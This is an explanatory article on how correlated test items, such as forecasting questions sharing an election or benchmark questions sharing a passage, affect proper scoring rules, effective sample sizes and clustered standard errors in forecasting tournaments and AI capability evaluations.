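# Scoring forecasts and AI evaluations when the test items are correlated

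## What a shared cause does to a score

In a forecasting tournament, people or computer models give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In a capability evaluation, an AI model attempts a list of tasks and is graded on each one. The overall score in both is usually an average over many items, meaning questions or tasks. The error bar, if there is one, is usually calculated as if the items were independent, but often they aren't.

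If a tournament opens two months before a presidential election and asks a hundred questions about policy in the following year, most of the answers will depend heavily on who wins. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in September 2024 whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. The election is a common cause, meaning an event or condition that moves the outcomes of several items together. A busy hurricane season is another, because it makes a yes more likely on every question about whether storm activity will exceed some threshold. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 1,499 questions that includes three such questions about the 2025 Atlantic season, covering whether it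 would bring at least 15 named storms, whether it would bring at least four major hurricanes, and its total storm energy.

Suppose the governing party has a 60% chance of winning, and each of the hundred questions asks whether one of its policies will be in force by the following December. If the party wins, each policy has a 90% chance. If it loses, each has a 15% chance. Given the election result, the policies succeed or fail independently. Before the election, the chance for any one policy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60%. This is the correct marginal forecast, which gives the probability of a single outcome and does not describe how the outcomes are correlated.

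### Scoring a single forecast

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 60% forecast that the policy is in force scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it is and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it isn't. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −ln 0.6 = 0.51 or −ln 0.4 = 0.92.

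The two scores part ways mostly over confident mistakes. Someone who says 99% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, just short of the maximum of 1, but a log score of 4.6, and the log score has no maximum. Both are in everyday use. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. (Some writers leave out the minus sign in the log score, so that higher is better. Paleka and colleagues do this.)

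What recommends both scores is that they are strictly proper. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises on average by reporting true beliefs, and it is strictly proper if nothing else does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and announces p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports 60% has an expected score of 0.24, a calculation that also appears in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). Reporting 70% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25. On the log score, the same exaggeration worsens it from 0.673 to 0.696.

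Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) point out in *Evaluating probability forecasts* that the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so the score rewards exaggeration. The zero–one score only checks whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives 51% and 99% the same score. Several papers on AI forecasters report it as accuracy, and Paleka and colleagues advise against making it the main measure.

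Under a proper score, the ideal forecaster comes out ahead in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that the choice of proper score can change how two imperfect forecasters rank, even with unlimited data.

### The expected score stays put and the spread grows

A forecaster who gives a probability of 60% on each of the hundred policy questions has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on each one. The expected average over all hundred is also 0.24, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent. The same result follows from considering each election outcome separately. If the party wins, about 90 policies come into force and the average score is about 0.18. If it loses, the average is about 0.33. Weighting these averages by the 60% chance of a win and the 40% chance of a loss gives 0.24.

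Honest forecasting also remains optimal when outcomes are correlated. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, proves that a sum of proper scores, one per yes-or-no outcome, is proper for the marginal probabilities under any joint distribution. This holds because the forecaster can optimise each term separately, and the best choice for each term is the true marginal probability. If every term is strictly proper, so is the sum.

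This depends on the total being a sum of item scores, and some popular measures aren't. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs (one event that happened, one that didn't) in which the forecaster ranked the event that happened higher. Byrne builds a case with four events:

- With probability 1/2, the first two happen and the others don't.
- With probability 7/16, only the third happens.
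- With probability 1/16, only the fourth happens.

Correlation can break the incentive to forecast honestly when the score isn't a plain sum. In Byrne's example, the first two events are the most likely, at 50% each, and the third has a probability of about 44%. Yet a forecaster who ranks the third event highest expects an AUC of 33/48, against 31/48 for the honest ranking, because the third event only happens alone and a lone success carries more weight in the AUC. Byrne calls the example "rather contrived" and shows that the problem goes away when the outcomes are independent.

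A shared cause harms a plain average only by raising its variance. The variance of an average of n scores is 1/n² times the sum of the n separate variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs, which are zero if the scores are independent. In the policy example, each score has a variance of 0.0096 and each pair has a covariance of 0.0054. The hundred variances add up to 0.96, and the 9,900 covariances add up to about 53. The standard deviation of the average is therefore 0.074, compared with 0.0098 for a hundred independent questions.

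Adding more questions about the same election doesn't help much. With a thousand of them, the standard deviation would be 0.0735, practically unchanged, because there would still be only one election, whereas with a thousand independent questions it would fall to 0.0031. Statisticians describe this loss of precision using the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would estimate the average equally precisely.

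A shared cause also makes rankings less reliable. Suppose a second forecaster overrates the governing party and says 70% on every question. This forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25, worse than the first forecaster's 0.24. If the questions were independent, the better forecaster would finish ahead about 82% of the time on a hundred questions and more than 99.9% of the time on a thousand. When the questions all depend on the election, the overconfident forecaster finishes ahead whenever the party wins, which is 60% of the time, no matter how many questions there are.

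The variance of an average score depends on the correlation between item scores, and correlation between outcomes is only a rough guide to that. Rewording half the questions so that "yes" means the policy is not in force would make many pairs of outcomes negatively correlated, but the forecasts on those questions would flip from 60% to 40% and every Brier score would stay the same. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every item whatever the election result, so that forecaster's average has no variance. A shared cause can also drop out of a comparison. If two forecasters' scores depend equally on the election, its result moves both scores together and has little effect on the score difference (one forecaster's score minus the other's on the same item).

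### Uncertainty, understanding and incentives

People who worry about correlated questions often have different worries in mind, and a fix for one of them can leave the others untouched.

One worry is the variance problem just described, which concerns how uncertain an average score is. The remedy is to use a standard error that allows for the correlation, or to choose less correlated items. Bosse and colleagues list independent outcomes among the qualities they want in a question set, partly for statistical power and partly so that forecasters don't gain too much from luck on linked outcomes.

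Per-item scores also don't measure whether a forecaster understands how outcomes move together. Suppose two people both give each of the hundred policies a 60% chance. One recognises that the policies depend on the same election and expects either about 90 to be enacted or about 15. The other treats them as independent and expects between 50 and 70. The second person has badly misunderstood the situation, but the two sets of marginal forecasts are identical, so their Brier and log scores match on every item whatever happens. Error bars can't distinguish them either. To do that, the organiser has to ask for a joint forecast, a probability distribution over all combinations of the outcomes, and score that.

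Summed scores take some account of how events relate, because they penalize contradictory forecasts. Suppose one event can't happen without another, and a forecaster gives 70% to the narrower event and 50% to the wider one. Saying 60% to both would earn a lower total Brier score if both happen (0.32 against 0.34), if only the wider one happens (0.52 against 0.74) and if neither does (0.72 against 0.74). The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for every set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, another set scores better whatever happens, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* extends the result to other proper scores. But our two people who say 60% to everything don't contradict themselves, so neither incurs this penalty.

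A contest may still fail to reward honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but a prize for first place encourages forecasters to maximise their chance of winning instead. The forecaster above who said 70% had a worse expected score but a better chance of winning. Computing a more careful standard error afterwards wouldn't remove that incentive; the organiser would have to change the prize rule.

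### This period, or every period that might have been

How wide should the error bar be, then? It depends on what the average is supposed to estimate, and there are two reasonable answers.

An organiser may want to know how well forecasters did on the events of this period. If the governing party won the election, the forecaster who said 60% on every item has an expected average score of 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The ordinary formula, which treats the items as independent, also gives 0.006. That is correct for this purpose because the election result is part of the period under study, so the organiser doesn't need to consider how scores would have differed under the other result.

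Lai and colleagues define this target as a forecaster's average loss against the actual but unknown probability of each event, given the history before it. They prove that, under mild conditions, the observed difference between two forecasters' average scores approaches the difference in that loss, even when the outcomes are not independent. In the example, the election result is part of the history by the time the policies are decided, so the relevant probability is 90%. A forecast of 70% was closer to that than a forecast of 60%. The overconfident forecaster therefore did better on this period's events, and a statistician can correctly report that with a narrow interval.

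Most readers of a leaderboard, though, want to know who will do well next time, which means performance over all the periods that might have occurred. For that target, the forecaster who said 60% is better, with an expected score of 0.24 against 0.25. The right standard deviation is 0.074, about twelve times what the ordinary formula gives, because the shared shock, which was harmless for the previous target, accounts for most of the uncertainty in this one.

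The hundred scores alone are not enough to determine which target is right. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that a researcher who samples whole groups of related units is justified in adjusting for correlation within groups because the population contains groups that the sample missed. They simulated a population of 100 groups, drew units at random from all of it, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The adjusted standard errors were much larger than the ordinary ones, yet the ordinary ones were accurate because the sample covered every group. A tournament held in one election year is close to the opposite case, because it covers only one election and the readers care about others.

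The same choice comes up in testing AI models. In its February 2026 *New Report* on evaluation statistics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) estimates generalized accuracy by treating the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". The choice matters a good deal if an evaluation contains ten translations of one maths problem, because a fresh draw would replace the problem along with all ten translations.

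Generalizing beyond the test questions is harder in forecasting, because a new sample requires a new period of history. Bosse and colleagues asked their 1,499 questions about the period from mid-October to the end of December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best average Brier score, 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and it ranked first in all 10,000 samples redrawn from the results. That is good evidence about those eleven weeks. But 121 of the questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 84 concerned hurricanes and extreme weather, and redrawing from the same results can't show how the scores would change if the hurricane season were quieter or the negotiations went differently. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, changing both the date of the forecasts and the date the questions resolve, so that any one election is still undecided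 in only one of the periods.

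## How many independent items a correlated set is worth

Suppose n items all have the same score variance, σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The covariance of each pair is then rσ². The variance of the average is the n variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the items were independent, the variance of the mean score would be σ²/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

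With r = 0.2, a hundred items have a design effect of 20.8, so they are worth 4.8 independent ones. An analyst who treats the hundred as independent will report a standard error about 4.6 times too small. Ten items are already worth 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 4.98. No number of items is worth more than 1/r, which is 5.

The ceiling exists because a shared cause puts the same error into every item. The variance of the mean is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n, where the first term comes from the shared error and stays constant, while the second comes from noise specific to each item and shrinks as n grows. In the policy example, the covariance of 0.0054 is 56% of the variance of 0.0096, which puts the ceiling at 1.78 independent questions. A hundred questions about the election's consequences are worth 1.76.

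Even a tiny correlation matters if enough items share it. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with a correlation of 0.01. The standard error should be 1.04 times the ordinary one, which assumes independence, when there are ten observations in a group, 1.41 times when there are a hundred, and 3.31 times when there are a thousand.

In real data, repeated AI judgments come close to the maximum number of independent judgments they can be worth. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge ten times whether each candidate answer agreed with a reference answer. In the half of the material that had equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, two ratings of the same candidate had a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81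 independent ones. For the model whose ratings were least correlated under the standard prompt, the formula gives 1.89 for twenty ratings and 1.99 for infinitely many.

Zhang and Martinez calculated this separately for right and wrong candidates, a precaution that is easy to miss. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) instead uses a single overall yes rate of 8.2% as its baseline, and reports that the votes of five AI models on each software package are worth about 1.6 independent votes. With that baseline, models that agree because they are all correct also count as correlated, so five flawless models would be worth exactly one independent vote. The 1.6 is therefore a poor guide to how often the models make the same mistakes.

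### More clusters or bigger clusters

Most question sets have several common causes. A cluster is a group of items that correlate with each other but not with items outside the group. With k clusters of m items each, the design effect depends only on the cluster size, so the effective sample size is km/[1 + (m − 1)r] and its ceiling is k/r. With r = 0.2 again:

| Layout | Items | Design effect | Effective sample size |
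|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cluster of 100 | 100 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 clusters of 10 | 100 | 2.8 | 35.7 |
| 50 clusters of 2 | 100 | 1.2 | 83.3 |
| 20 clusters of 10 | 200 | 2.8 | 71.4 |
| 10 clusters of 100 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 48.1 |

An organiser with ten clusters of ten items gains far more from adding another ten clusters of ten (100 extra items) than from making the existing clusters ten times as large (900 extra items). Suppose the true average score difference between two models is a third of the standard deviation of a single difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, a test needs the equivalent of about 71 independent items. Twenty clusters of ten are just enough, but ten clusters are too few however large they are, because they are never worth more than 50 independent items. Clinical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole hospitals or schools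 to a treatment. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, found that a trial with few clusters may be unable to reach 80% power.

Survey planners take this into account. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes a national survey that could examine 40 to 50 people in each sampled place. Going from 40 to 50 adds 25% more people but raises the design effect by 4% to 15%, so the effective sample size grows by only 9% to 20%. The planners concluded that adding places was more efficient than adding people in each place.

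For elections, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, write the variance of a forecaster's accuracy over N states and T elections as σ²(1 − r)/(NT) + σ²r/T. Adding states shrinks only the first term. Splitting states into counties or precincts doesn't shrink the second term either, and they expect it to raise r, since neighbouring precincts share polling errors and local campaigns.

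When clusters differ in size, adding questions can make the plain average less precise. Fifty unrelated questions are worth fifty independent items. If fifty questions about one election are added, again with r = 0.2, the plain average of all hundred is worth only 16.9. The election questions get half the weight in that average but are together worth only 4.6 items.

### Other counts for the same hundred items

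An effective sample size applies to a particular estimate, and the figure of 4.8 applies to the average. Another popular measure uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of items. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one independent pattern of movement. A hundred items with r = 0.2 have one pattern in which they all rise and fall together, with an eigenvalue of 20.8, and 99 patterns in which some rise as others fall, each with an eigenvalue of 0.8. Squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares gives an effective sample size of 100²/496, or about 20.

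In *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999) ask how many independently varying patterns a weather map contains. They define this number as the number of independent, normally distributed variables whose sum of squares would fluctuate as much, relative to its mean, as the map's total squared departure from average conditions. This definition makes it the right count for estimating a variance.

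The eigenvalue measure is n² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations, while the count for an average is n² divided by the sum of the correlations themselves. Squaring turns a correlation of 0.2 into 0.04, which raises the ceiling from 1/r, or 5, to 1/r², or 25. Using the eigenvalue measure's value of 20 to put an error bar on the average would make the bar half as wide as it should be.

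Geneticists need a third kind of count when they test many neighbouring DNA variants at once. They correct for the number of tests, and correlated tests should count for less than the same number of independent ones. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* lists several eigenvalue formulas for this count. Two of them give 81 and 96 for our hundred items. None of these figures is wrong, but an "effective number" is hard to interpret unless its purpose is stated.

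The distinction matters in practice because the eigenvalue measure is now used in AI evaluation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied it to 22 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The six benchmark scores on one public leaderboard behave like 1.7 separate measurements, and two of the six have a correlation of 0.96. These correlations are calculated across models, so a high correlation means that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. This can help identify redundant tests, but it doesn't measure how uncertain one model's average is.

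A thousand-task test of whether models can call software functions, for instance, scores 1.5 on this measure. If its tasks were drawn independently, one model's average would still have the precision of a thousand tasks. The 1.5 means that a single dimension of ability accounts for most of the differences between models, which Sha and Zhao count as a strength in a test with a narrow purpose. The measure also depends on which models are included. For the leaderboard, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subsets of models.

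### Which correlation matters in a comparison

A leaderboard compares forecasters, so the variance that matters most is that of the score difference. For forecasts p and q of an outcome y, the difference in Brier scores is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2y(p − q).

The y² terms cancel, and only the last term is random. The variance of the total difference over many items is therefore

4 × Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ),

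where the sum runs over all pairs of items and includes each item paired with itself. An item on which the forecasters agree drops out. For any other pair of items, the correlation between the two score differences has the same size as the correlation between the outcomes. Its sign depends on whether the forecasters disagree in the same direction on both.

The outcomes of the policy questions have a correlation of 0.56. The forecaster who says 60% to everything and the rival who says 70% always disagree in the same direction, so the differences between their scores are as correlated as the outcomes. The standard deviation of the average difference is 0.074. The hundred questions are worth 1.76 independent ones, and the better forecaster finishes ahead only 40% of the time.

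If the rival instead forecasts 70% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, the rival's expected disadvantage is still 0.01 per question. But a win for the governing party now helps the rival on one half and hurts on the other, and the two effects cancel. The standard deviation falls to 0.0065, below the 0.0098 that independent questions would give. For this comparison, the hundred linked questions are worth about 229 independent ones, and the better forecaster finishes ahead about 92% of the time. The effects cancel this fully only because the two halves are the same size and depend equally on the election. With real questions, some of the election's effect would remain.

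So the same question set can be nearly useless for comparing one pair of forecasters and excellent for comparing another, which means no single effective sample size can describe a tournament. The common cause, not the wording, determines what counts as the same direction, because swapping "yes" and "no" in a question leaves its Brier scores unchanged.

When two models find the same items hard, their scores on each item are positively correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes noise. Miller recommends this subtraction wherever feasible. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance of the comparison. Positive correlation between the score differences on separate items increases that variance. Both kinds of correlation are present in the 60% against 70% contest. Subtraction reduces the standard deviation from 0.165, the figure for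 two unrelated sets of scores, to 0.074, and almost all of what remains comes from the election.

### When only one outcome can happen

Mutually exclusive outcomes are negatively correlated, since a yes on one question forces a no on the rest. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal asking whether he will become pope. If every cardinal has a 1% chance, the correlation between any two outcomes is −1/99. A hundred equally correlated items can't have a lower correlation, because the design effect is already zero at −1/99 and anything lower would make the variance of their mean negative.

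If a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of being elected pope, the total Brier score is 0.99 whoever wins. The average score therefore has zero variance, so the formula for the effective sample size divides by zero. The eigenvalue measure squares the correlations, so it ignores their sign and gives an effective sample size of 99, even though there was only one conclave.

Paleka and colleagues use the conclave example to show how correlated questions affect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives each of the hundred candidates a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated whoever wins, because the conclave elects exactly one of them. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others. If a front-runner wins, this forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the 10%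 forecasts come true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do.

If a forecast gives each of five front-runners in a conclave a 10% chance, the share of them who win will be either 20% or zero, because at most one can be elected. That share can't match the stated 10% in a single conclave, even if 10% is exactly right for each candidate. It could match only over several conclaves.

Proper scores handle the case better. The informed forecaster's total Brier score is 0.85 if a front-runner wins, which is better than 0.99, and 1.04 if an outsider wins. If the informed forecaster's probabilities are right, the expected total is about 0.95, so the extra knowledge improves the score on average. But the comparison still depends on one event with roughly even odds, even though there are 100 questions.

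### Weighting the items

If fifty election questions make an average worse, an obvious response is to give them less weight. The best weights are those that add up to 1 and minimize the variance of the weighted average. Moving a small amount of weight from one item to another lowers this variance whenever the first item has the higher covariance with the weighted average. At the minimum no such move can help, so every item must have the same covariance with the weighted average. The weights are therefore proportional to C⁻¹1, where C is the covariance matrix of the scores and 1 is a column of ones.

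For clusters with equal variances and a common r, an item in a cluster of size m gets a weight proportional to 1/[1 + (m − 1)r]. With r = 0 all items count equally, and with r = 1 each cluster counts as one item. Each cluster's total weight is proportional to its effective sample size, and the effective sample size of the whole set is the sum across clusters. In the mixed set of fifty unrelated questions and fifty election questions, the election block gets 8.5% of the weight instead of 50%, and the effective sample size rises from 16.9 to 54.6. (Metaculus also gives linked questions less weight in its AI tournaments.) Weighting doesn't help with a hundred equally correlated items, because the best weights are equal and the effective sample size stays at 4.8.

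The general formula can give an item a negative weight. For two items whose scores have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance-minimising weights are 1.07 and −0.07. A negative weight rewards a forecaster for doing badly on that item, so the total is no longer a proper score. Positive weights fixed in advance keep it proper. The formula also relies on a covariance matrix that nobody knows exactly. Bretherton and colleagues urge great caution with a related use of the inverse covariance matrix, because it gives patterns with very little variance as much influence as the dominant ones, and measurement error is probably large in those low-variance patterns.

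A more serious objection is that the weights change what the score measures. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.10 on the election questions and 0.20 on the unrelated ones, and another averages 0.20 and 0.12. With equal weights the first is ahead, 0.15 to 0.16. With variance-minimising weights the second is well ahead, 0.127 to 0.192. The variance-minimising scores are more precise, but they mostly measure skill at the unrelated questions. If the organiser wrote fifty election questions because readers care about the election, those scores no longer measure what the tournament was meant to measure.

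Medical statisticians have debated the same question about trials that assign whole hospitals or practices to a treatment. *CRT-Estimands Framework* distinguishes the effect for the average participant, where each person counts equally, from the effect for the average cluster, where each cluster counts equally. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, point out that the two effects can differ when outcomes depend on cluster size, and that an estimator designed for one may then be biased for the other.

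The same objection applies to AI leaderboards. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark. Equal weighting is also a choice, and with two benchmarks correlated at 0.96, it in effect counts one ability twice.

It is safer for an organiser to choose weights that reflect what the score should represent, and then calculate the resulting variance, than to choose weights that minimise the variance. Minimising the variance is reasonable if a forecaster's expected score is the same in every cluster, because the weights then don't affect the quantity being estimated. But equal expected scores are rarely plausible when one cluster is about elections and another is about hurricanes.

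### Estimating the correlation from one event

These calculations assume that r is known. With many clusters, we can estimate it from the data. If scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the overall average, r is positive. Zhang and Martinez could estimate r because that half of their material had 150 candidate answers, even though each was its own cluster and appeared only once. They needed many clusters with a similar correlation. Clustered standard errors also rely on having many clusters.

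With a single election, there is no other election to compare it with. Its result moves every score in the same direction, which shifts the average, but the spread around that average reflects only the noise specific to each item. In the policy example, that spread has an expected variance of 0.0042, against a true variance of 0.0096, and the missing 0.0054 can't be detected from the hundred scores. *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, a commentary on a trial with one cluster per treatment, describes the same problem as having zero degrees of freedom for estimating the variance between clusters.

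The eigenvalue measure fails more misleadingly because it still returns a number. Bretherton and colleagues show that a single observation of a field gives an estimate of 1, whatever the true number is, and that T observations never give an estimate above T. When T is about equal to the true number, the estimate is roughly half that number.

The correlation then has to come from another source, such as earlier periods. The German health survey took its range of 0.005 to 0.036 from a previous national survey. For elections, this approach works if the next one affects the questions about as strongly as past ones did, which is harder to justify when the questions are new.

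An organiser can also estimate the correlation from conditional forecasts, which are people's judgments of how likely each outcome is under each election result. In the policy example, the chances of 90% and 15% imply a covariance between two policies of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.135, which gives the correlation of 0.56. The estimate is only as accurate as those judgments, but an organiser can collect them before the election, when nobody knows which forecaster they will help.

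When neither source is available, an analyst can try a range of values for the correlation. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* reports a survey of 536 people in 12 class sections, but the records no longer showed who belonged to which section. Assumed correlations from 0.01 to 0.10 gave effective sample sizes from about 373 down to 100. The paper states that this can't establish how much the clustering affected its results.

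For a leaderboard, it may be more useful to calculate how much correlation would make a lead statistically insignificant. Suppose one forecaster leads another on a hundred questions that share a cause, and the lead is three standard errors when calculated as if the questions were independent. The lead stops being significant at the 5% level once the design effect exceeds 2.34, which happens when the correlation between score differences exceeds only 0.014. For a lead of five standard errors, the correlation would have to exceed 0.056.

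Even these thresholds assume that the average difference follows a bell curve, which it doesn't when it depends on one election with two possible results. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 70%, the second leads by about 0.05 if the governing party wins and trails by about 0.10 if it loses, and differences in between are unlikely. Reporting those two numbers and the probability of each result is more informative than reporting any standard error.

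## Error bars for capability evaluations with related items

A tournament about one election has a single cluster, but AI evaluations often have dozens or hundreds, so an evaluator can measure the effect of clustering from the scores themselves. The clusters come from how people write tests. Reading benchmarks such as DROP have many questions about each passage. MGSM has 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages. The 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, and nearly half of the tasks are from one project, the web framework Django.

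Safety researchers often write many variants of one scenario. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied when language models refer distressed users to professional help. Their 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, with five wordings for each combination. Many evaluators also ask a model the same question several times because its answers vary.

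### Miller's clustered standard error

A clustered standard error allows for correlation within clusters. Miller took the technique from the social sciences and wrote it for AI evaluations as

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The triple sum takes every pair of different questions in the same cluster and multiplies their differences from the average. If a model tends to get all of a passage's questions right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to SE₀. The formula leaves out pairs from different clusters because it assumes that the clusters are independent.

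An easier calculation gives nearly the same result. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each question's score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If a model scores 70% overall, a passage on which it gets all ten questions right has a total of 10 × 0.3 = 3 and contributes 9 to the sum of squares. Ten unrelated questions would contribute 2.1 on average. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate an intra-cluster correlation, or assume that it is the same in every cluster.

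Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error gives the effective sample size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
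| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

On DROP, the 95% interval extends 2.6 points either side of the score instead of 0.9. The interval for RACE-H, a set of reading questions from exams, hardly changes, because each passage has only three or four questions and they are weakly correlated. In MGSM every problem appears exactly ten times, so the ratio implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28, and ten translations of a problem provide about as much information as 2.8 independent problems. They provide more than a single problem would because a model can solve a problem in one language and fail it in another. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading benchmarks are probably too narrow.

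### Averaging each cluster first

Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, and Miller averages their scores. The variance of a model's overall score comes partly from which questions are on the test and partly from luck in individual answers, and more attempts per question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Treating every attempt as a separate question would wrongly suggest that the variance could fall to zero.

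When all clusters are the same size, averaging each one and applying the ordinary formula to the averages gives almost exactly the clustered standard error. Benson and colleagues used this method to test how earlier conversation affects referrals, averaging the results for each symptom and running paired t-tests on the 42 averages. They call this conservative because it assumes a correlation of 1.0 between all samples for a symptom.

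That description looks mistaken. If prompts about the same symptom are only weakly correlated, their random variation partly cancels in the average, so the 42 averages vary less. Their spread therefore reflects the actual correlation. With 42 equal groups, the t-test's interval is only about 4% wider than the interval from Miller's formula. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 1.0 would give each symptom's average the variance of a single prompt. With 20 prompts per symptom and a true correlation of 0.2, that would double the error bar.

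So the method is less cautious than Benson and colleagues suggest, but it is a sound default. In their largest effect, instructing a model to play a fictional character reduced referrals in all eight models, in most cases by over 50%, which would still be clear with a much wider interval. The interval's width matters more for their finding that an earlier message showing signs of a disorder significantly raised referrals in two models and lowered them in one.

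### Comparing models

For a comparison, Miller applies the same calculation to the score differences:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)],

where d_ic is one model's score minus the other's on question i in cluster c, and d̄ is the average difference. This sum includes each question paired with itself, so it needs no separate term for the ordinary error.

The ratios in the table don't carry over to comparisons between models, because subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels the difficulty a passage poses for both. If two models struggle with the same passages, clustering could triple the standard error of each model's DROP score but barely change the standard error of the difference.

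Clustering also affects how large a test needs to be. Miller calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. If the score differences were as strongly clustered as the MGSM scores, the evaluation would need about 3,400 questions.

Leaderboards compare many models at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits a single mixed-effects model to all their scores:

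score = overall average + model effect + cluster effect + question effect + noise.

The analyst estimates each model effect as a fixed number. The cluster and question effects are "random", meaning the analyst treats them as draws from bell curves and estimates the widths of those curves.

For one model's average score, the mixed-effects model agrees with Miller's formula when the covariance between two questions in the same cluster is the same for every pair and every cluster. The two methods can disagree when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, because the mixed-effects model pools all the clusters into one estimate. If clusters differ in size, it also reweights them, which can change the average. It can also miss clustering altogether. When Mandujano Reyes fitted it to weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, the software sometimes estimated both variances as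 zero.

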